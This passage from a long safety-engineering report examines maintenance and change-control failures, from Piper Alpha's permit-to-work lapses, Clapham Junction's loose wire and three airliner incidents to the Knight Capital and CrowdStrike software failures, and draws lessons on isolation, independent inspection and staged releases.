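This is the most likely sequence, but nobody has proved it. The fitter, Terence Sutton, was among the dead. According to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, a lawyer at the inquiry conceded there was no direct evidence of how Sutton had fitted the flange, but asked the inquiry to infer that he had fitted it badly. The lawyer for Sutton's employer called this speculation. The tightness of the bolts matters more for assigning blame than for preventing similar accidents, because nobody had tested the flange for leaks or strength, and the operators should not have been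 able to send condensate to it at all.

### Why the fire grew

Occidental built Piper Alpha to produce oil and later added a gas plant next to the control room and below the living quarters. The walls between the modules could resist a fire but not an explosion, and nobody properly reconsidered them when the gas plant was added. Management of change is meant to ensure that kind of review. The explosion wrecked the control room and broke a condensate line in the next module, where oil caught fire.

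The platform had pumps that could start automatically and spray seawater on a fire. Its crew switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, because the pumps had once sucked a diver into an intake pipe. He survived, and the intakes were later covered with grilles. Starting the pumps was still dangerous for anyone within about 5 metres, but the neighbouring platform Claymore left its pumps on automatic unless divers were working near the intakes. An earlier audit had recommended the same practice for Piper Alpha, but the platform did not adopt it. When the fire broke out, the pumps were on manual, so someone had to go to them to start them. Two men put on breathing apparatus and set out to do this but were never seen again, and no water from the platform's own system reached the fire.

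Automatic pumps might not have saved the platform. The explosion may have broken the water main, scale often blocked the spray nozzles, and water could not have put out the oil fire. But water might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to prevent or delay their rupture, which did most of the damage.

Oil from two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, also fed the fire. Their oil normally joined Piper Alpha's on its way to shore. The emergency valve on Piper Alpha's pipeline seems not to have closed tightly, so some of this oil flowed backwards and out of the broken pipe. It spilled onto the deck below, a steel grating that should have let it drip into the sea. Divers had laid rubber mats over the grating, so the oil collected there and burned against the gas pipelines. Tartan began shutting down its oil production only at about 10.40 pm, and Claymore only at about 11 pm.

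Macleod and Richardson conclude that stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped, but stopping the gas almost certainly would not have, because the pipelines already held far more high-pressure gas than the other platforms could burn off in time. The first gas pipeline burst at about 10.20 pm, releasing about 3 tonnes a second, some 3,000 times the average rate of the original leak. Two more burst at about 10.50 and 11.20. The platform began to collapse, and a four-storey accommodation block slid into the sea with at least 81 men inside.

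The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but smoke covered the landing deck within about a minute of the first explosion. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, some by jumping from as high as 50 metres. Two rescuers also died when an explosion destroyed their boat, bringing the death toll to 167. Smoke killed at least 109 of the victims.

### The life of a permit

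A permit to work is a written authorisation that states the job, its hazards, the isolations in place and who may return the equipment to use. Isolation means separating the equipment from every source of energy or dangerous material, and proving that it is separated. The permit for removing Piper Alpha's relief valve should have gone through eight steps.

A permit to work starts with a request in which the crew states what it wants to do, to which piece of equipment and for how long. The description has to be narrow because all the later checks depend on it. Chemical Processing's *Lessons From Deadly Permit-to-Work Failures* explains that a crew that finds it needs to do slightly more cannot simply carry on, since the isolations may not cover the extra work. On Piper Alpha, there were two requests for the same pump, and they were handled separately.

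For the hazard check, someone who knows the plant visits the site and considers what could go wrong, including what happens if the job stops halfway. On Piper Alpha, it would have been useful to ask what to do if no crane was available by 6 pm. Permits there were generally poor. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2013) notes that they commonly lacked signatures and gas test results.

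The operators then isolate the equipment, which for a pump means cutting the power, closing the valves on both sides and draining what is left inside. Pump A had no power and its valves were closed, but nobody had locked them, and there was no solid plate in the pipe to stop the flow if they opened.

An operator next proves the isolation by opening a drain or vent to confirm that no pressure remains, and by pressing the start button to confirm that the motor has no power. The fitter evidently opened the pipe without being hurt, so the isolation was good enough during the day. Once he had covered the pipe with a blind flange, the flange was also a barrier and needed its own test, but nobody tested it.

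When the permit is issued, the person responsible for the plant and the crew leader sign it, and a copy goes where the operators can see it. Piper Alpha's staff kept suspended permits in the safety office instead of the control room, and filed them by trade. An operator who wanted to know what was missing from pump A would have had to look through the permits for each trade that might have worked on it.

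Each permit should list the other permits on the same equipment, so that anyone who cancels one sees the rest without having to search for them. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* confirms that the pump and valve permits did not refer to each other. The two were probably kept in different places, and the operators found only the pump permit. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers, concludes that the operators could have learned of the missing valve only by going to look.

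At a shift handover, outgoing staff should tell incoming staff about every unfinished job. Occidental's procedure also required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site and sign the permit together. But maintenance and operations changed shifts at the same time, and the operators were busy with their own handover, so maintenance staff got used to signing the permits and leaving them in the control room or the safety office. The lead operators did not discuss suspended permits at their handover. If maintenance had finished half an hour before the operators' handover, both groups could have followed the procedure.

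Maintenance ends with the return to service, when somebody checks that every job on the equipment is finished, inspects it, removes the isolations and only then lets the operators start it. On Piper Alpha, the operators could remove the isolation for one job without anybody checking whether a second job relied on it.

Lord Cullen found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that they were not trained in it and that nobody monitored it. An accident that killed a contract rigger on Piper Alpha in September 1987 had already exposed the weaknesses of both the permits and the handovers, but Occidental did not correct them.

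### Locks, tags and two barriers

A tag is a label on a switch or valve showing who is working on the equipment and why nobody should operate it. The tag is only a warning, but a lock can stop people from operating the equipment. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the switch or valve and keeps the key. When several crews work on one pump, the operators lock the switches and valves that isolate it and put the keys in a box, and each crew then puts its own padlock on the box. Nobody can start the pump until every crew has removed its padlock.

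If Piper Alpha had used such a box, the valve fitter's padlock would still have been on it at 9.45 pm, whether or not anybody found his permit. An operator could have cut it off, but he would have known he was overriding somebody. With paper alone, operators can't tell a lost permit from a finished job. Locks are therefore the better safeguard against a mistaken restart, provided that workers fit them before they open anything and that a supervisor can't casually borrow a spare key.

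The two-barrier rule addresses a different danger, a closed valve that leaks. It requires at least two independent barriers between a dangerous fluid and the place where the crew opens the pipe. A common arrangement, called "double block and bleed", is two closed valves in a row with a small open drain between them. If the first valve leaks, the fluid runs out through the drain to a safe place instead of pressing on the second, and operators can see from the drain that the first valve is leaking. For longer jobs, crews often insert a spade, a solid plate between two flanges, because it has no moving parts and nobody can open it by pressing a button. The crew has to open the pipe to fit the spade, so the valves have to protect them while they do it.

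The 1989 explosion at the Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena showed the danger of relying on a single valve. Adding a second valve makes a plant much safer only if one mistake can't open both. On 4 June 2025, at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, an engineer doing a task for the first time accidentally opened the two motor-driven valves that isolated a furnace. Flammable gas flowed back into the furnace and exploded. Nobody was seriously hurt, but Shell put the damage at about $95 million. Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion* reports that the control screen showed three almost identical valves whose labels differed mainly in the last digit. The second valve protected the furnace if the first one leaked, but it added little protection against an operator who confused the valves on the screen. A lock on either valve's power supply would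 have prevented the same mistake from opening both.

### Deer Park: a safe pipe next to a live one

Isolation also fails if the crew opens the wrong pipe. At the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, operators had emptied, purged and isolated a section of pipe for maintenance. On 10 October 2024, two contract workers instead opened a flange on another pipe about five feet (1.5 metres) away, according to AIHA's *CSB Releases Update on Investigation of Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release* (2024). That pipe belonged to a running unit and contained pressurised hydrogen sulfide, a highly poisonous gas.

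The gas killed one of the two workers at the flange. It then drifted downwind and killed another who couldn't escape, Seba (2026) reports in *US Chemical Safety Board faults Pemex in 2024 fatal accident*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) found that more than 27,000 pounds (12 tonnes) escaped, and 13 other people went to medical facilities. Two neighbouring cities told residents to stay indoors. The leak lasted nearly an hour, until the refinery's emergency team bolted the flange together again.

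In its final report, the Board blamed the lack of a standard system for identifying equipment. KEDT (2026), a Texas broadcaster, adds that the operators had not labelled the equipment clearly or followed written procedures. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary PEMEX (PEMEX R2)* also lists shortcomings in alarms, contractor management and the conduct of operations.

At Deer Park, the crew needed a mark on the exact flange to open, and somebody who knew the unit to walk there with them and point to it. These steps are cheap, take a few minutes and matter most when the crew are contractors. More locks or a second valve on the isolated pipe would have protected the wrong place. The Board's chairman, Steve Owens, called the release "a completely preventable mistake". On this evidence he was right, although the mistake began with the refinery, not with the two men at the flange.

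### Gunvor: an accident without an established cause

At about 11.30 am on 13 August 2026, an explosion at Gunvor Energy's tank terminal in Rotterdam killed one person and injured five. Six people were disconnecting pipes at the time to take the installation out of use and dismantle it, according to Nieuws.nl's *OVV onderzoekt dodelijk ongeluk bij tankbedrijf Rotterdam* (2026). In October, the Dutch Safety Board announced an investigation into, among other things, how the companies involved controlled the risk of opening the pipes. The Dutch Labour Inspectorate is also investigating.

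Neither has published a cause. Accounts from the day of the explosion differ on what work was being done. PortNews quoted a Gunvor spokesperson as saying something may have gone wrong while workers were disconnecting pipelines. Politis' *One killed others injured in Rotterdam refinery explosion* cites a spokesperson's statement to the news agency AFP that a subcontractor was working on a tank manhole, an opening people can climb through. The police said it "appeared to be a workplace accident", according to The Maritime Executive's *Explosion Kills One and Injures Others at Fuel Storage* (2026).

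It is therefore too early to call Gunvor a failure of permits or isolation. The workers may have had a sound permit and met an unexpected pocket of vapour, or they may have had no adequate isolation. The case does show that dismantling a plant can involve the same dangerous step as repairing it. Dismantling may even be harder to control, because pipes unused for months can still contain fuel and the people who knew them best may have left.

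### When permits become paperwork

Many people who work with permits complain that they become a formality, with a supervisor who has a queue at the door signing whatever is put in front of him and the signature giving everybody false confidence. H2tools (2025), a website on hydrogen safety, describes one such site. Workers lined up each morning to see one of three permit approvers, who asked a few cursory questions and signed without leaving the conference room. Day-shift work could start promptly, but none of the approvers had seen where it would take place.

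On Piper Alpha, the operations representatives often didn't inspect the site before they suspended or closed a permit. According to one comment in AIChE's case history, people "knowingly and flagrantly" disregarded the procedure. In the Norwegian leaks of 2008–2011, too, a second person had often skipped the check that should have caught the error.

Adding more signatures is a poor remedy. Shell's plant in Monaca relied on 11 administrative controls, or rules that people had to follow, to keep gas from flowing back into the furnace. If each control independently stopped nine mistakes out of ten, all 11 would fail together once in 100 billion times. An explosion happened there within a few years of the plant's opening, so the controls were probably much weaker than that or not independent. Both are plausible, because a hurried or inexperienced person can miss several rules for the same reason.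 The Chemical Safety Board recommended an engineered control to physically prevent the backflow.

These cases don't show that plants would be safer without permits. Investigators and auditors find the permits that failed, but nobody counts the jobs in which a permit stopped somebody from opening a live pipe. A large plant may also have dozens of jobs in progress at once, more than any operator can remember. But a permit is only a record of the isolation and the checks, so the protection it gives depends on how well they were done.

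Sites can respond by issuing fewer permits. AIChE's *Field Review of Permits* suggests that sites estimate how long each permit takes and set a maximum for each issuer. If a proper check at the site takes 20 minutes and crews expect to start within an hour of the shift change, each issuer can handle three permits. A site that needs 30 permits every morning then has to find ten issuers, stagger the starts, or stop requiring permits for jobs such as painting an office.

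Operators should not reduce the number of permits by putting several dangerous jobs on one permit. Okoh and Haugen (2014), in *Application of Inherent Safety to Maintenance-related Major Accident Prevention on Offshore Installations*, warn against this and say that Piper Alpha allowed it. On 6 July, however, the pump and the valve had separate permits, and splitting the work between them caused trouble. A better arrangement is one permit for each job and one shared list of isolations for each piece of equipment.

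Site checks are the most convincing safeguard because they test the equipment rather than the paperwork. The person who issues the permit visits before the work starts, and again before anybody suspends or closes the permit. On Piper Alpha, a visit to the valve before the night shift started the pump would have been enough to reveal the hazard. Managers also need to audit these checks. Lord Cullen wanted audits to cover what people actually do as well as the written procedure, and Macleod and Richardson suggest auditing on a night shift. These checks and audits take up experienced staff's time, which is probably why sites skip them.

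Electronic permit software can do the cross-referencing by displaying every open or suspended job on a pump and preventing the release of an isolation that another job still needs. Okoh and Haugen favour it for its step-by-step prompts, and think Piper Alpha's procedures were probably so complicated that people took shortcuts. The software would have dealt well with the lost sheet of paper and the filing by trade, but only if somebody had entered the relief valve as part of pump A. A system that listed the valve under its own number, 504, and the pump under another could have shown pump A as free to start. Software also makes it easier to approve a permit from a desk, so a site that adopts it should require the issuer to visit the equipment and record the visit there, for instance by scanning a code on the flange.

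## Errors left behind by finished work: Clapham Junction and three aircraft

The valve job on Piper Alpha was unfinished, and a permit recorded this, but the night shift never found the permit. Before the train crash at Clapham Junction and the failures of three airliners, each job was complete as far as anyone knew, so there was no warning to find. The equipment also seemed to work normally, in one case for eight weeks.

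### A wire in a relay room

At about 8.10 am on 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of another that had stopped in a cutting near Clapham Junction station in London, then struck a third, empty train coming the other way. The crash killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. Every signal the crowded train's driver passed had allowed him to proceed. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the report of the public inquiry, traced the failure of the last signal, WF138, to a single old wire.

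Signals like WF138 detect trains electrically. A current through the rails of each section of track keeps a relay, an electrically operated switch, closed. When a train enters the section, its wheels short out the current and the relay opens, which turns the signal red. A power cut also opens the relay, so trains stop, which is safe. A stray connection that carries current around the relay is dangerous because the signal can then show green or yellow with a train in the section.

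British Rail was replacing the signalling around Waterloo, most of which dated from about 1936. On Sunday 27 November, a senior technician, Brian Hemingway, rewired WF138's circuit to run through an additional relay. The old wire bypassed that relay, so he needed to disconnect it at both ends. He left it attached to its fuse at one end. At the other end, he took it off its terminal and pushed it aside, but did not cut it shorter, tie it back or tape over the bare metal. For two weeks the loose end touched nothing and the signal worked.

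On 11 December Hemingway replaced a neighbouring relay, which was slightly larger and heavier than a car battery. This disturbed the wiring, and the bare end moved back against its old terminal. The fault was hard to notice because the signal still turned red once a train reached the next section of track. The next morning 28 trains passed safely because they were far enough apart. A few drivers saw signals change in an odd order, but assumed that the signalman was changing their route. The driver of the following train saw WF138 turn red and stopped at the next signal to telephone the signalman. He trusted WF138 to protect his train from behind, but he had stopped in the one section where a train did not keep that signal at red.

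### The count that nobody made

A wire count would have exposed the error within minutes. In this check, one person reads out how many wires are attached to each terminal, and another compares the number with the wiring diagram. Hemingway's diagram showed one wire on the fuse, but two were attached.

In a functional test, by contrast, the tester operates the equipment and checks that it responds correctly. WF138 would have passed on 27 November because the loose end was still clear of its terminal. It would have failed on 11 December, but British Rail did not require a testing engineer when a technician swapped a relay for an identical one. Even a test of the new relay might not have included WF138, since the damage was to adjacent wiring.

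British Rail Southern Region's instruction SL-53, issued in May 1987, required wire counts. The supervisor on 27 November had never received it and expected Hemingway to count his own wires as he worked. The testing engineer was a stand-in on his third weekend of testing. He had a copy but did not think he was responsible for carrying it out, and he assumed that supervisors or technicians did the counting. He still signed a certificate saying that the work had been tested in accordance with SL-53. His predecessor had drafted the certificate without reading the instruction.

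British Rail had also received a clear warning. In November 1985 a signal near Oxted, in Surrey, showed green when it should not have, partly because somebody had connected two wires to a terminal meant for one. In its internal report, British Rail told all the depots to make full wire counts. It then took 18 months to issue SL-53 and held no training course on testing before the Clapham accident. Hidden believed that the accident would not have happened if the railway had responded properly to the Oxted failure.

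### Overtime and supervision

In the 13 weeks before the accident, 28% of the workforce worked seven days a week, and another 34% had one day off a fortnight. Overtime was voluntary and well paid, and Hemingway doubled his basic salary of £8,000 by working it.

Hidden rejected exhaustion as the explanation for Hemingway's mistake. The weekday workload was moderate, Sundays included hours of waiting, and Hemingway said he had felt fit. Hidden thought that working for weeks without a day off had probably dulled Hemingway's concentration. When a colleague interrupted him with a question about the work outside, he forgot that he had not finished. This account is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, because Hemingway could not remember what had happened.

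Overtime also explains only half of the error. Leaving the fuse connected was out of character for Hemingway, and more rest might have prevented it. But he had pushed old wires aside without shortening them or tying them back for his whole 16-year career. Nobody had told him this was wrong, and many of his colleagues did the same. Only training or supervision could have corrected the habit. Either disconnecting the fuse or securing the loose end would have prevented the accident.

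The supervisor spent that Sunday doing manual work on the track with a gang and never entered the relay room. He was short of people and thought highly of Hemingway's work. Staffing depended on who had volunteered, while the workload followed a plan made in early 1986, when the department had more staff. Visiting the relay room might not have helped, because by his own account he usually inspected the racks by walking past them in poor light without a lamp.

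### Flight 855: one routine on three engines

The Lockheed L-1011 has three engines, partly so that it can keep flying if one fails. On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, flying from Miami to Nassau with 172 people on board, lost all three engines after mechanics had made the same mistake on each.

Mechanics made the mistake during an inspection meant to protect the engines. They periodically remove each engine's chip detector, a magnetic plug in the oil system, and check it for metal particles, an early sign of engine trouble. The plug needs ring-shaped seals to keep the oil in, but the mechanics had fitted none on Flight 855's engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the mechanics for not following the procedure, supervisors for repeatedly letting them ignore it, and management for not taking similar incidents seriously enough.

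According to the NTSB's *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, the aircraft took off at 8.56 am. About 19 minutes later, the crew received the first warning of low oil pressure, shut down the affected engine and turned back. The second engine stopped at 9.28 and the third at 9.33. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 (roughly 4,000 metres to 1,200) before the crew restarted the first engine and landed using it. Nobody was hurt. The first engine probably still worked because the crew had shut it down early.

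A small calculation with invented numbers shows why three engines gave so little protection. Suppose that mechanics leave the seals off once in 1,000 jobs. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all three engines lack seals is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion

Now suppose that one omission in ten has a cause that affects all three engines, such as a batch of plugs supplied without seals. The chance is then

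1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000

The shared error makes a triple failure 100,000 times as likely. It also makes extra care less effective. If mechanics forget the seals a tenth as often, the risk of a triple failure from independent errors falls by a factor of 1,000, but the risk from a shared error falls only by a factor of ten.

Eastern had good reason to expect the mistake. In a letter, the NTSB counted 12 earlier incidents of oil loss on Eastern's engines of this type, all since September 1981. In eight of them the crew had to shut down an engine, and in three of those the chip detector had no seals.

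Staggered maintenance means doing the same job on redundant parts at different times. If mechanics had serviced one of Flight 855's engines per visit, the missing seals would have disabled only one engine, and the airline would have found out before anyone worked on the next. Staggering makes it much less likely that all of an aircraft's engines lack seals on the same flight, though it doesn't reduce the number of missing seals. This is the main reason airlines avoid identical work on every engine during one visit.

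American rules for twin-engine airliners on routes far from an airport (14 CFR 121.374) generally forbid doing the same work on both engines during one visit if a mistake could disable them. When an airline can't avoid this, it must use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person directly supervise the work, and then test the result. These precautions are weaker than servicing the engines on separate visits, because two technicians who take their plugs from the same faulty batch can make the same mistake. Separate visits help only if the first error is noticed before the next visit.

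### Flight 191: a shortcut that cracked the pylon

On 25 May 1979 the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 tore off during take-off from Chicago. According to the NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc. DC-10-10, N110AA* (1979), the pylon that attached the engine to the wing and about three feet (0.9 metres) of the wing's front edge came off with it. The aircraft climbed to about 325 feet (100 metres) and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

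Airliners can normally climb after losing an engine, but Flight 191 could not because the damage also released the hydraulic pressure that kept the slats extended. Slats are surfaces at the front of a wing that let it fly more slowly. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, a page by the US aviation regulator, explains that the airflow pushed the slats on the outer left wing back in. That wing then stalled, losing much of its lift, at a speed where it would have kept flying with its slats extended.

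Eight weeks earlier, mechanics had removed the engine and pylon to carry out two modifications. The manufacturer recommended removing the engine before the pylon. American's engineers had written a different procedure, in which a forklift lowered both together and later lifted them back. Flight Safety Australia's *Shortcut to destruction* reports that this saved about 200 hours of labour per engine and cut the number of systems to disconnect and reconnect from 79 to 27. The shortcut therefore had a safety argument in its favour, because fewer reconnections meant fewer chances to leave something loose.

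But the engineers had not analysed what would happen if the forklift malfunctioned or its driver made a mistake, according to *The Deadliest Crash*, an AVM Magazine article by Guzzetti, a former accident investigator. When mechanics refitted the pylon, it struck the fitting on the wing and cracked. Investigators found a dent that matched the fitting's shape. The crack was about 10 inches (25 centimetres) long, according to an NTSB letter, and the aircraft flew another 430 hours before the pylon gave way.

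Someone had to examine the metal to find the crack. Running the engine after the job would not have revealed it, because the damaged pylon was still strong enough to hold the engine. A management-of-change review could have helped earlier by treating the use of the forklift as a new procedure and assessing what a misaligned lift would do to the pylon. That effect was not obvious from the design. In *Case Study American Airlines 191*, Albright criticises the designers and the FAA for failing to consider how easily maintenance could damage the pylon.

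The error affected more than one aircraft. The NTSB had found cracks in the same area on two other DC-10s. Continental and United also removed the engine and pylon as one unit, and United used an overhead hoist to do it. Staggering the work on an aircraft's pylons would have given little protection, because eight weeks passed between damage and failure, and mechanics could have cracked the second pylon before the first one broke.

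### Flight 1282: four bolts and no record

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet (4,500 metres) after leaving Portland, Oregon. Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 landed safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where an extra exit could go. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) concluded that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

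On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff at the factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets next to the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which had supplied the fuselage, was responsible for replacing them. Only Boeing's staff could open the plug to give access to the rivets, and opening it meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's procedure also required a removal record, an electronic document listing each step needed to restore the part and who must sign for it, including a quality inspector.

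A message on 17 September reminded colleagues to create a removal record before removing anything. Somebody opened the plug the next day, but investigators found no record of it. By the evening of 19 September somebody had closed it again, during a shift when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph from that evening shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty. Nobody inspected the plug, because there was no removal record to prompt an inspection. The NTSB never established who had opened or closed it.

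Boeing's engineers calculated that either of the two lower bolts alone, or the two upper ones together, would have kept the plug in place. A worker could therefore have forgotten any two of the four without causing the accident. But because the record was missing, nobody had the task of refitting any of the bolts, so the redundancy gave no protection. Over earlier flights, the plug had moved upwards by fractions of an inch, too little for a pilot to notice in a routine pre-flight check.

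The instruction on removal records was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than reasons to write a record. Staff had struggled to comply with it for at least ten years. They also had little practice with door plugs. The factory built at least 30 aircraft a month, but the NTSB found removal records for opening or removing a door plug on only six aircraft from 2022 until September 2023. The most experienced member of the door team was on leave on both days.

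Boeing has since revised the instruction and now allows only people with extra training to start a removal record. This should improve the records people write, but somebody could still open a plug without one. The NTSB's recommendations, as summarised in FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*, include redesigning the plug and retrofitting aircraft already in service. A plug that can't close fully without its bolts would be a stronger safeguard because it would work even if the paperwork was missing or wrong. A cheap interim measure is to tie the removed bolts to the opening in a labelled bag, where whoever closes the plug will see them.

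### Which check finds which error

The table shows what each check could probably have found if somebody had done it properly just after the work:

| Case | Functional test | Independent inspection | Record of parts to remove or refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clapham Junction | Nothing on 27 November | Two wires on the fuse | Both ends of the old wire |
| Flight 855 | Oil leaks, if the engines ran long enough | Missing seals, before the plugs went in | The seals, if it listed them separately |
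| Flight 191 | Nothing | The crack, if the inspector examined that part | Nothing, since every part was there |
| Flight 1282 | Probably nothing | Empty bolt holes | Four bolts |

Functional tests look weak here partly because the errors they catch don't lead to accidents. They can also find design mistakes that an inspector will miss when comparing the work with the drawing. In May 1988, British Rail put altered signalling into service near Queenstown Road, the next station after Clapham Junction. The drawing had left one section of track out of a signal's controls, so a wire count could have matched the drawing. Simulating a train in each section would have revealed the fault, but the tester apparently did no functional test. A driver noticed the fault three weeks later, on straight track where he could see the train ahead.

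A test after maintenance should therefore reproduce what the equipment will have to do in service. Testing a signal should include checking that it turns red when a train is in any section it protects, and an engine should be run long enough for a leak to appear. The test should also cover any neighbouring equipment the crew has disturbed.

### Is a second inspector independent?

A second inspector adds little if he is likely to make the same mistake as the first. Hidden concluded that neither of two more established testing engineers would have made a wire count if he had been on duty at Clapham Junction. One had ignored SL-53, and the other, who had run testing for the whole region, admitted to a "blind spot" about wire counts. The earlier nuclear example assumed that a checker misses one error in ten, but checkers in this department would probably have missed nearly all errors of this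 kind.

Several checkers can also rely on the same faulty document. In August 2017, trains collided at London Waterloo after engineers had added temporary wiring to the signalling without the required safeguards and left it in place when the line reopened. Nobody died. Slides for *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), the investigation report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, show that the wiring was missing from the sheets that testers used for their wire count. The testers apparently excluded the extra wires from the count instead of reporting them. The report warned that the railway industry might be forgetting the lessons of Clapham.

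The rivet repair on the Alaska aircraft is a better example of independent checking. On 6 September 2023 a mechanic and a quality inspector, both contractors for Spirit, signed to confirm that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's own quality staff looked the same day and found that somebody had only painted over them. Spirit later said the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. This is only one case, but it suggests that a checker should come from a different team where possible and look at the equipment before reading the paperwork.

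For a wire count, the checker can write down the number of wires on each terminal before seeing the diagram, which is harder to do from habit than ticking a box. The inspection also has to happen while the work is still visible, since nobody can see a missing seal once the plug is in.

Independent inspection takes a second skilled person's time, and a fitter who expects somebody to check may take less care. A site can't inspect every job this way. It should start with work in which a single mistake could disable several redundant parts or go undetected in a functional test.

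## Software changes: Knight Capital, 2012, and CrowdStrike, 2024

All three engines of Flight 855 stopped because mechanics left out the seals on each one. A software company can do similar damage with one mistake, because it sends copies of the same file to every machine, and they can arrive within seconds. Most software faults are therefore common-cause failures.

### Knight Capital: seven servers out of eight

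Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its systems bought and sold shares that no customer wanted for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

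The system, called SMARS, took a customer's order (the "parent") and split it into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to stock exchanges and other trading venues. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was opening a new programme for small investors, and Knight had written code so that its customers could take part. A yes-or-no flag in each order determined whether SMARS used the new code.

Years earlier, the same flag had activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test Power Peg again. This left a latent error, because Power Peg would now send child orders endlessly if activated. In 2012 Knight meant to delete Power Peg and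 reuse its flag for the new code.

Knight installed the new code on the eight SMARS servers in stages, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Comparing the files on all eight servers, the software equivalent of a wire count, would have revealed the omission. The staged installation gave little protection because orders for the new programme presumably did not start arriving until 1 August.

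That morning, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

From about 8.01 am, about an hour and a half before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

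### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then ran Power Peg too, because incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it in the old software.

Rollback, which means returning a system to its last known good version, is usually a sensible first response. But the old version of SMARS worked properly only if it received no flagged orders, and Knight rolled back the software without stopping those orders. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been safer, but staff had no guidance on when to do that.

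Nothing stopped SMARS automatically either. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits. A simple comparison of incoming and outgoing orders would have caught the problem, because SMARS made 4 million trades while processing 212 orders. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a halt after five minutes would probably have prevented most of it.

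Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices. It corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Knight settled with the SEC over the 2012 failure for a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), which was small compared with the amount it lost in that failure.

### CrowdStrike: the twenty-first value

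CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, includes a sensor that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. The sensor works partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, an update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services, including airlines.

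CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch in the sensor released that February. The new version could apply detection rules to the channels through which Windows programs communicate. CrowdStrike had defined 21 values that a rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. If a rule examined the 21st, the sensor would read past the end of the list into other memory, and Windows would crash.

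For almost five months, the sensor never had to look up the 21st value, because the tests and the first four sets of live rules used a wildcard there, which matches anything. One of the two rules released on 19 July required a specific value. A program called the Content Validator had checked both rules and approved them, because its checks were based on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values.

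CrowdStrike released the update at 4.09 am UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. The sensor loads early when Windows starts so that it can catch malicious programs before they run, and many computers crashed again when it loaded. To repair a computer, staff had to start it in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the faulty file, GeekWire reported. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that they had to do this on every computer unless they could automate it. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again.

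### Why "content" escaped the checks on "code"

CrowdStrike had two ways of updating the sensor, which CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes:

| | New sensor version ("code") | New detection rules ("content") |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests, including stress tests | Content Validator, plus one stress test for each new type of rule |
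| Order of release | CrowdStrike's own computers, then early adopters, then everyone | Everyone at once |
| Customer's choice | Could stay one or two versions behind | No comparable choice |

A cautious customer who deliberately ran an older version of the sensor still received new rules at the same time as everyone else.

CrowdStrike classed the rules as configuration data and said after the crash that they were "not code or a kernel driver". This was technically correct, but the rules determined what software in the kernel read, so a bad rule could crash a computer just as bad code could. The Stack, a technology news site, observed that CrowdStrike had relied on the validator instead of testing the updates on actual machines. CrowdStrike should have based its checks on what a change could do rather than on the type of file. The exemption for a "replacement in kind" creates the same loophole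 at chemical plants.

CrowdStrike had a good reason to send new rules to customers without waiting for a new version of the sensor, because attackers change their methods. But the update of 19 July was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by an hour or two would probably have done little harm.

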